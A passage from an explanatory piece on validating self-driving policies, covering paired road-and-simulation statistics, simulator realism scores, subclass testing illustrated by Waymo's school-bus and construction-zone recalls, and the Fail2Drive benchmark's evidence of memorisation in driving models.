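The figures in the intersection example come from a test by Luo and colleagues, who took 138 intersection episodes from road tests of an end-to-end model and rebuilt them in a neural reconstruction simulator. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the log and then let the same policy drive for eight seconds. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle at the end of each simulation.

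The correlation was 0.995. The road episodes alone gave an average of 10.56 (presumably in metres), and the correction lowered it to 9.59. The variance fell by 83%, from 1.0374 to 0.1776, which narrows the 95% margin of error from about ±2 metres to about ±0.8. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of road episodes, so matching this precision on the road alone would take 138 × 1.0374/0.1776 episodes, or 807 after rounding up. The variance formula gives a slightly higher figure, 870, because Luo and colleagues estimated the variances behind the 807 figure directly from the data.

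Even with a perfect correlation, the 138 episodes could have counted as no more than 919, the number of pairs and extra simulations together. An extra simulation is therefore never worth more than one road episode. With weaker correlations, it is worth much less:

| Correlation between road and simulation | Road episodes that 138 pairs are worth, with 781 extra simulations | With unlimited extra simulations |
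|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 870 | about 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
| 0.7 | 236 | 271 |
| 0.43 | 164 | 169 |
| 0.07 | 139 | 139 |

The formula assumes that the extra simulations contain the same mix of situations as the road episodes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real collections of recordings often favour interesting or dangerous moments. If the 781 extra recordings had come from busier intersections, the method would have wrongly lowered the estimate. The actual correction was about one metre, and chance alone would often produce one that large, so there is no sign of this error.

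### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A biased simulator can still be useful. If it places every vehicle two metres too far away, the extra two metres appear in both simulated averages and cancel out. If it doubles every distance, the slope halves, and so does β.

The method can't make up for errors that vary unpredictably from one situation to the next. Luo and colleagues also tested how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

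They then trained a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculated that the method would now need only 145 pairs instead of 200, but this excludes the 50 training pairs, so the real reduction is about five pairs.

The correlation also depends on which situations the tester includes. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues combined real and simulated trials of a robot arm that picks up household objects. Across four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same.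 The simulator evidently predicted that one position would be harder than the others, but not which objects the arm would drop in the easier ones.

NVIDIA's correlation of 0.995 comes from road distances that varied widely, because some intersections were crowded and others nearly empty. The published variance gives a standard deviation of about 12 metres. Even with a correlation of 0.995, predicting the real distance from the simulated one still leaves a typical error of about 1.2 metres. That hardly matters for an average over such different intersections, but it can be the difference between a comfortable gap and a collision.

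### From distances to crashes

A simulator that predicts distance or lane position well may be much worse at predicting crashes. Distance varies smoothly and depends largely on the layout of the traffic. A crash may depend on whether the policy brakes 0.2 seconds earlier or later, so a small error in the simulated images or brakes can reverse the result.

Luo and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.43, for a measure more directly related to danger, though they were comparing two kinds of simulation with each other. They used open-loop runs, which take less computation, to predict how often the time to collision fell below one second in closed-loop runs at intersections. Time to collision is the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. By the formula, this correlation would reduce the variance by only about 13% with the 565 pairs and 1,320 extra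 runs they used.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving models' scores on NAVSIM with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. NAVSIM's progress score predicted the closed-loop ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight models, so this is weak evidence that the collision score predicts the closed-loop ranking.

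Crashes are also too rare to measure the correlation with a sample of this size. If a policy crashes in one of every 10,000 intersections, 138 road episodes will almost certainly include no crash, so every F is zero. The slope is then zero too, so the simulator results don't affect the estimate, and the method gives a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty.

This is an extreme case of a problem that Badithela and colleagues identify in Sim2Val. Sim2Val's margin of error relies on a variance estimated from the sample, which can be too low when the sample is small. Their method, SureSim, uses bounds that hold for any number of trials if the trials are a random sample and the score has a known minimum and maximum. These bounds are wider than Sim2Val's. In their best case, with 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval by only 14%.

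No valid method can make up for the shortage of crashes without further assumptions. If the simulator misses no crash in 138 pairs, the formula for crash-free miles shows only that the simulator misses crashes in fewer than about 2% of situations, with 95% confidence. A million more simulations would not lower that limit, because they contain no information about what the simulator misses.

### Testing whether a simulator is too optimistic

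Near misses are more common than crashes, so testers can compare near-miss rates with far fewer drives. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The simulator appears to understate the near-miss rate by 1.15 percentage points, but chance affects both rates.

A rate p measured in t scenarios has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/t). This is 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, and the standard error of the difference is

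√(0.81² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.88 points

Zhao and colleagues require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two points of each other. They treat the difference as a bell curve centred on −1.15 with a standard error of 0.88. Only 83% of the area under the curve lies between −2 and +2, so the simulator fails the test.

Failing this test does not prove that the simulator is optimistic. If the true rates were equal, chance would make the simulated rate at least this much lower about one time in ten. A test for optimism alone would put an upper limit on the plausible shortfall, which here is about 2.6 points with 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues note that a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to test for optimism separately.

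The tester in the example next doubles the simulations to 4,000 and finds 102 near misses, a rate of 2.55%. The 83% figure rises to 91%, which is still too low. Most of the rise comes from the higher simulated rate. The 500 road scenarios account for 86% of the variance in the original comparison, so running more simulations reduces the variance only slightly. The tester then improves the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes.

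Based on 50,000 runs, the improved simulator's near-miss rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%, but the 500 road scenarios only narrow the road rate to between about 1.8% and 5.0%. A developer who keeps adjusting the simulator until it agrees with the same 500 scenarios may also fit it to chance variation in that sample, so the final check should use new road data.

Pairing would make this test more sensitive, just as it does when a developer compares two software versions on the same recordings. Suppose the tester runs the same 500 scenarios on the road and in the simulator, and gets 17 near misses on the road and 11 in the simulator, with 10 scenarios producing a near miss in both. The results then disagree in eight scenarios, and in seven of those the near miss happened only on the road. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least seven of the eight disagreements would be near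 misses that the simulator missed only about 3.5% of the time.

Comparing pairs also shows whether near misses have the same causes in simulation and on the road. Zhao and colleagues warn that a simulator can match the overall rate while producing entirely different failures. Near misses may also be a poor guide to crashes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubt that the relationship holds in difficult, rare cases.

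### Comparing the same drive on the road and in simulation

The image comparisons described earlier used positions on the recorded path. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting a policy drive the same street in reality and in simulation. The policy was a small network that steered from a single camera, while a separate controller kept the speed at 20 km/h. The street was a 450-metre residential road in Munich with three bends and parked cars.

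The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA, a widely used simulator with computer-game graphics, and ran the policy three times in each setting. On the real street, it finished every run. With CARLA's own images, it never finished, leaving the road twice and crashing once after about a fifth of the route. Replacing those images with ones from Gaussian splatting removed these false alarms, and the policy finished all three runs.

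The simulated car still drove differently from the real one. In the version with splatted images, it was outside the corridor used for the comparison 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. Half a metre matters on a street narrowed by parked cars. The simulated steering also had 26% less jitter, so a developer could have thought the policy was steadier than it is.

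By one standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the splatted images were 85% closer to the real ones than CARLA's were. This improvement was enough to raise the pass rate from zero to 100%, but not to reproduce the car's path. The pass rate is based on only three runs, and a policy that finishes 40% of its runs would still finish all three about 6% of the time. The reconstruction contained no moving traffic, so the test could not show whether the policy would react to other road users in the same way.

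Waabi, a Canadian company developing driverless trucks, has turned this kind of comparison into a single score. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports that the company's simulator, Waabi World, is 99.7% realistic. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, lets the same software drive from the same starting point and compares the two paths. The formula is

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

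In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun says that when a truck moves forward 30 metres, the simulator can predict positions to within 10 centimetres. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, and Waabi has run many thousands of them.

Urtasun argues that matching overall statistics between simulation and the road is not enough. A truck might brake hard equally often in both, but do so in simulation because it wrongly detects pedestrians and on the road because it mistakes scraps of tyre for an obstacle. Comparing individual drives, as Waabi does, would expose this difference, so it is a sounder test than comparing totals.

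The score itself is harder to interpret, because highway trucks travel far in a short time. In 20 seconds at 30 metres per second, a truck travels 600 metres, and 0.3% of that is 1.8 metres. An error of that size along the road is usually harmless, but a sideways error that large would put the truck partly in the next lane. Waabi's post doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

The score can also hide a serious error near the end of a run. Suppose the real truck brakes at 4 m/s² for the last two seconds and the simulated truck doesn't brake at all. By the end they are eight metres apart, which could decide whether the truck stops short of a car or hits it. If the score divides each error by the distance travelled so far and averages over the run, it will still be above 99.9%. The same mistake halfway through would lower the score by several points, because the gap would keep growing.

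Waabi describes the 99.7% as an average, so thousands of uneventful drives could also mask a few very inaccurate ones. The five examples in Urtasun's post are ordinary lane changes, exits and merges. In a syndicated article in TTNews, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival developer Wayve, calls 99.7% a strong result but considers its significance unclear without technical details. The score is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary highway driving over short periods. To support claims about emergencies, Waabi would need to publish separate results for hard braking and close encounters.

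### Whether the simulator is harder to validate than the car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that showing a simulator to be faithful is as hard as validating the driving policy. In a footnote, they say it is even harder than creating a safe driving policy. They imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. The developer then switches to a policy that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, so its accuracy for the old policy does not guarantee accuracy for the new one.

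The objection is right about the overall rate of fatal crashes. The dangerous error is a crash that happens on the road but not in the simulator. Showing that such errors are rarer than human drivers' fatal crashes would take about 275 million paired miles without one, the same distance RAND calculated for the car itself.

Developers can use simulation for narrower claims, though, which are much easier to check. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that engineers judge a simulator by its intended use, so one that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Suppose the claim concerns a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. On a test track with a dummy, a policy might fail in 20 of 200 trials. If the simulator reproduces all 20 failures, it misses at most about 14% of such failures, with 95% confidence. This check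 takes 200 short track runs because the tester stages the danger instead of waiting for it on the road.

Developers can also check parts of the simulator separately, for example by measuring braking distances on a track or comparing a detector's performance on real and simulated images. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) describes a study in which detectors missed more objects in simulated scenes than in real ones, so the simulator was too pessimistic in that respect. Chakra also repeats a warning that simulations are "doomed to succeed" because people can use them to prove anything. Paired tests give some protection against this, as long as the developer freezes the simulator's settings before seeing the road results.

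When the policy changes, the developer has to repeat some of this work. The 138 pairs in Sim2Val came from a single policy, so a new version needs its own road episodes to check whether the correlation still holds. This requires far fewer than 807 road episodes per version, but it would almost certainly miss an odd manoeuvre that occurs once in 100 million situations. Staged tests would miss it too, because nobody would know to stage it. The developer would have to look for it after release by watching how other drivers react to the new version.

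## Testing rare situations separately, and Waymo's failures at stopped school buses

Any American developer would know to include a stopped school bus in its tests. Drivers must generally stop when a bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, and wait until the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past buses that had their stop arms out. The cars hit nobody, so these failures did not affect the company's good crash record. To catch a fault like this before release, a developer has to test the situation as a subclass with its own pass mark.

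### How to test a subclass

The developer first names the class of situation and defines success. For school buses, success might mean that the car stops before it reaches a bus with flashing red lights and stays there until the lights go off and the stop arm folds in.

Engineers then search their logs for examples, a process they call mining. The car's perception software has usually labelled the objects in each log already, so a first search might return every scene with a stationary school bus within 50 metres of the car. People check the results and discard scenes where the bus was only parked. The search will miss any bus that the software mistook for a truck, and those scenes are the most important ones to test. Developers therefore also need examples that don't depend on the car's labels, such as video from cameras on the buses.

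Driving logs seldom contain enough encounters with stopped school buses, so engineers vary each one in simulation. They can change the car's lane, when the red lights come on, the traffic behind the bus and how long the bus waits. They then score the school-bus scenarios separately and compare the result with a threshold chosen for that class.

An average over all scenes would almost completely hide a failure in a rare class. The overall failure rate is

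F = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of scenes in class i and fᵢ is the failure rate within it. If stopped school buses make up 1 in 10,000 scenes and the policy fails in 20% of them, they add only 0.002 percentage points to F. Suppose the policy also fails in 1% of all other scenes. To distinguish the extra 0.002 points from chance, a developer comparing two versions on random scenes would need about 190 million scenes for each. If every scene came from the school bus class, 14 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

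By the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Finding 3,000 school buses would take 30 million randomly chosen scenes, which is why developers mine for them.

The 3,000 encounters must also be independent. A developer could reach that number by varying 30 recordings 100 times each, but if all the variations of a recording tend to give the same result, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

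Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too lenient for a large fleet. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo says its cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 2,000 of those involved a bus that was loading or unloading, a policy that just met the limit would pass two buses illegally every week. Allowing one illegal pass per school year would require a limit of about 1 in 72,000, and proving on the road that a policy meets it would take three school years without a failure.

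### The violations in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

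The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its bus-camera video. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that no bus driver had reported a Waymo (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). But the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymos by late October (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

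Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on November 5 that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that the total had reached 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, and that five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one of them, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused.

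Those five violations do not prove that the new software failed. Waymo installed it gradually between November 5 and November 17, so some of the cars may still have been running the old version.

On December 10 Waymo filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, although it had already updated all the cars. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and the software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had improved the cars "to a level better than human drivers".

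The violations continued after the update. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished installing it. Early that month the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed the tests, and by mid-January the district's total was 24.

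One of these, on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on a wide Austin street. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker, who advises the cars from a distance. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out, but the worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

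On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, a recall query, to examine whether the recall's remedy had worked. The agency said it did so because most of the incidents found in the first investigation happened after November 17, 2025, when the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

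### Whether regression testing should have caught the fault

In the recall filing, Waymo traces the defect to a combination of two features. Its cars were already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release then changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

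The dates fit this explanation. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first event it attributes to the defect happened on September 22. Regression testing should find this kind of fault, since the old version waited in situations where the new one drove on. If the new version failed at 1% of stopped buses, running both versions on 300 recorded bus stops would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it failed at 0.1%, Waymo would have needed 3,000 stops for the same chance.

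These numbers assume that the simulation reproduces the fault, which it may not. The car's first reaction was often correct, and the mistake came later, while the bus was still loading. A bus can stand for longer than the 20 seconds of a typical simulated drive, so the car would have passed a test that ended soon after it stopped. The new predictions could also have been more accurate on average, and the update would then have looked like an improvement in a test of the prediction software alone. Road testing may not have helped much either, because the weeks before an August 20 release fall mostly in the school holidays.

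Some of the violations may have occurred before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. Waymo's filing also mentions "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that the earlier rate was not zero. A regression test detects only differences between two versions, so it cannot find a fault they share. The developer also needs a fixed threshold for the class, so that a version fails whether its fault is old or new.

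In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks why Waymo did not act sooner if the fault was old, and how the fault got through validation if it was new. He adds that a new fault would undermine arguments based on accumulated miles. Waymo's account supports him, because its cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and none of those miles could have revealed a fault introduced in August.

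Koopman also suspects that Waymo had moved towards end-to-end learning, which he expects to handle ordinary driving well but to be hard to correct in unusual situations. The filing does not show whether he is right about Waymo, because a faulty interaction between predictions and a rule about priority vehicles could also occur in a modular system.

### A class that is too narrow

The recall describes one type of failure, in which a car stops or slows for a bus and then drives on because its software determines that the car is in the way. A week earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had defined the problem more broadly, as any pass of a bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so or finishing, as well as any pass while the stop arm was out.

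| Behaviour | In the recall's description | In NHTSA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, concludes that it is blocking the bus, drives on | Yes | Yes |
| Passes without slowing down | No | Yes |
| Stops, gets a wrong answer from a remote worker, drives on | No | Yes |
| Passes as the stop arm starts to open | No | Yes |

The second row matters because in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Austin's head of school transport also told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop. If engineers build a test only from the recall's description, they will collect scenes in which the car stopped and then moved off. An update could pass all of them while the car still failed to notice some buses.

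A class of situations defined by the cause of a failure is useful for checking a particular repair. But to decide whether the cars are safe around school buses, the developer needs a class defined by what the car must do, regardless of why it might fail.

The January 12 incident also shows that testing the driving policy alone isn't enough. The car stopped and correctly sent a question to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. Suppose cars request help at one stopped bus in ten, and remote workers wrongly answer "No" in 1% of those cases. If the car always follows the answer, the workers' mistakes cause one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses, even if the network never makes an error. A complete test would include wrong answers from the remote worker and require the car to keep waiting when its own sensors detect flashing lights.

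The parking-lot test in Austin was probably too small and too simple to reveal the remaining faults. Even if each of the two cars had met a bus once a minute for four hours, 480 encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. A parking lot also has little of the surrounding traffic that might lead the software to treat the car as being in the way. The test may still have served its other purpose, which Waymo described as collecting data on the buses' various light patterns.

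### Whether the remedy worked

Most incidents came after the remedy, so Waymo had not solved the whole problem by November 17. This does not mean the remedy had no effect, because the recalled software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. The fleet has also grown, and more people were looking for violations after the first cases.

Austin's figures allow a rough comparison because the same cameras were running before and after. The district counted 19 violations by November 20 and five more by mid-January, about five school weeks later, excluding holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight in that time. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the figures are consistent with either a real improvement or no change.

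The absence of citations since March 2026 is much better evidence. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and early November. If the district kept checking its videos and issuing fines as before, luck cannot explain a drop to zero, so something improved, although it may have been the remote workers' training or the cars' routes rather than the driving software.

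Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because a car that nobody records doesn't get one. Koopman notes that the evidence came mainly from Austin because its buses had cameras, while Atlanta depended more on witnesses. In late 2025, Atlanta's courts could not process ordinary tickets for driverless cars, so the police mailed notices of violation to Waymo instead.

Waymo's claim in December that its cars were already better than human drivers had less support. Koopman compared 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars with some 7,000 by the human-driven cars in the area, and estimated that Waymo's rate per vehicle was roughly ten times as high. But NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 Waymo cars and two million miles a week imply that each car drives 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as far as a private car. Per mile, Koopman's ratio falls to about three. Most of the 24 violations also happened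 before the update was complete, so the comparison cannot refute a claim about the updated software, but Waymo has not published the figures that would support it.

A reader of Koopman's second post objects that it may be worth accepting worse behaviour in a few rare situations if robotaxis prevent many more injuries overall. If the district's demand had led human drivers to replace 200 Waymo cars for those eight hours each school day, and Waymo's national safety advantage held in Austin, there might have been one extra injury crash every six or seven weeks. Had the Waymo cars kept running, they would have illegally passed about ten school buses in that time at the original rate. Which is worse depends on how often a child is hit during an illegal pass, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

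Waymo had less disruptive options than a full withdrawal. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops, putting safety drivers in the cars or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. This last option would sometimes delay a passenger behind a parked bus, which seems acceptable while engineers look for the cause. It would not help if the software failed to recognise the bus, so Waymo might have needed to combine it with one of the others. Koopman would apply his standard of a careful and competent driver to each situation separately, which is reasonable for school buses because the correct behaviour is simple and the car can almost always wait.

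Much of the information outsiders need to judge Waymo's testing is unpublished. In December 2025 NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which tests and simulations Waymo had run on the problem, and what criteria it had used. The answers do not appear to be public. The recall filing describes the validation of the November update only as "successful". It does not show whether Waymo had a separate school bus test before August, how many encounters any such test contained, or whether the August release passed it.

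### Gates, chains and closed freeway lanes

An earlier recall concerned collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions by Waymo's cars between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo says it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. It finished updating the cars on December 26, 2024, and recalled the old software on 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. These failures were easier to count than illegal passes of school buses, because hitting a gate leaves evidence of contact.

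A separate test for barriers could have measured progress during those two years, when the fleet had too few collisions to measure it by. The last collision in the filing happened on December 11, while Waymo was still installing the update, so we can't tell much from the dates about how well the finished remedy worked. Waymo claims only that the remedy "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision.

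Waymo's failures at freeway construction closures resemble the school bus case more closely, because they returned after a repair. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless cars by June 29.

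The problem recurred between October 1 and November 6, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its operating limits on November 6, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on November 9. Two days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). None of these incidents caused a collision or injury.

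The lanes in the autumn incidents were closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. A test based on the Phoenix ramp signs would not have covered the Bay Area cones, and a test based on cones might not cover a row of police cars slowing traffic. As with the school buses, a class defined by the required behaviour ("do not enter a closed lane") would include all these closures, and engineers could then vary how the closure looks.

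The failures also came in groups, with five of the Phoenix cars making the mistake on one day and all seven Bay Area cars on another. Cars with the same software tend to misread the same closure in the same way, so the 13 entries in April and May are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Likewise, if 500 cars drive correctly past one well-marked construction site, the developer learns a lot about that site but much less about the next one.

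On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other follows a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but crossing vehicles blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. As in many of the school bus cases, the car reacted correctly at first but didn't keep waiting. A test therefore has to continue until the car has permission to move.

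## Unfamiliar scenarios and the deliberate search for crashes

Developers can write separate tests only for kinds of situations that someone has thought of. A policy may also pass a test because it has learned the particular buses, cones or signs in it, then fail when they look different. Andreas Geiger, who heads a computer vision group at the University of Tübingen, thinks this problem is widespread in research because teams usually train and evaluate their models on the same scenarios. What looks like strong performance "may just be strong memorization", he wrote in a post that Futurism quotes.

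To measure the effect, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, added 17 new classes of scenario to CARLA, the simulator with computer-game graphics.

### Familiar and altered routes

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes, with an average route length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road with the same traffic. The familiar route has a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving, and the altered route changes one thing. For example, a pedestrian crosses on the familiar route and a zebra crosses on the altered one. If a policy stops for the pedestrian but hits the zebra, differences in the road or traffic can't explain the failure.

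A failure would mean little if the altered scenario were impossible, so the researchers also ran a rule-based driver that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. It succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, which shows that the scenarios are solvable. The result does not show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the rules to cover the new scenarios.

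They then tested seven trained models, running each one three times:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
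| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, and poor vision cannot be the reason because it also receives exact object positions. It had scored best of the seven on both the familiar routes and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, so a developer choosing by either score would have picked the model whose success rate fell most in unfamiliar situations.

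### Which changes did the damage

Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down the results for HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models that did well on the familiar routes. The score here combines the success rate with a driving score that deducts points for infractions.

| Type of change | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The car must do something new | Trucks block the whole road, so the car must wait | −53.6% |
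| The car must steer around something new | A construction site has lost its warning sign | −33.6% |
| The car must slow down for something new | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| The car should ignore something new | A construction site stands beside the road | −4.4% |

The first row probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. Some altered routes have a blocked road or people walking in the lane, while the familiar versions have nothing on the road, so the altered routes are harder as well as less familiar. The failures are still serious. SimLingo hit the people walking ahead of it in 87% of cases. All four models scored zero when a wall stood across the road, usually with a large photograph of a road printed on it. Even TransFuser++ drove into the wall, although it has lidar, which detects a wall whatever is printed on it.

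Failures after small changes that leave the car's task the same are better evidence of memorisation. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at the standard construction site but zero when the researchers removed the cones, even though a large warning sign remained in the lane and the model still received its position. TransFuser++ scored 33 at the standard site and zero without the warning sign. Each model had evidently learned to change lanes for a particular object rather than for anything that blocks the lane. The falls to zero are hard to explain otherwise, although the scores come from very few routes, with 100 pairs divided among 17 classes, or about six per class.

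Some failures are less dangerous than the scores suggest. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when something such as snow or stickers partly covered the signs. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line.

Holding back some recordings from training is therefore not enough to test for memorisation. The developer also has to hold back whole classes of situation and vary the objects a policy might be using as cues.

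### How an unfamiliar test becomes familiar

Newer models do better on Fail2Drive, but their success rates still drop considerably on the altered routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that BridgeDrive's success rate falls from 95% to 75% and TFv6's from 93% to 71%. Both models beat the original seven on the altered routes, but their drops of 20 and 22 points are larger than the original models' average drop.

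Training can reduce the drop in performance on unfamiliar scenarios without using the test scenarios themselves. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a policy that learned from situations it had reached through its own driving, as Lao Siji did in AlpaSim. The RoG-DAgger policy succeeded about as often as SimLingo on the familiar routes and about 11 percentage points more often on the altered ones. It also slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, a scenario absent from its training.

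Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but a team can adapt to a test without retraining a network. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surrounded trained driving models with separate programs for tasks such as passing an obstacle. AI coding agents studied the system's runs and revised those programs, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. Averaged over familiar and altered routes, the success rate of the driving model SimLingo was 67% alone. With the programs added, it was 80% before they were revised on Fail2Drive and 92% afterwards.

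Only the 80% measures performance on unfamiliar scenarios. The later revisions also seem to have taught the system something general, because they raised its driving score from 39 to 47 on Longest6, a set of 36 routes that the team kept out of the revisions. But a developer who wants to test the revised system on unfamiliar scenarios now needs new ones. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers one alternative, which tests planners on unfamiliar city layouts and on recovery after a disturbance.

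### Searching for a crash

People invented the scenarios in Fail2Drive, but in an adversarial search, an algorithm looks for dangerous scenarios. It might start with a car cutting in front of the ego vehicle and vary the gap, the speeds and the timing. After each simulation, it measures how close the two vehicles came and adjusts these values to bring them closer, until they collide. Engineers call this falsification because a single collision can disprove a claim that the policy handles every such cut-in safely.

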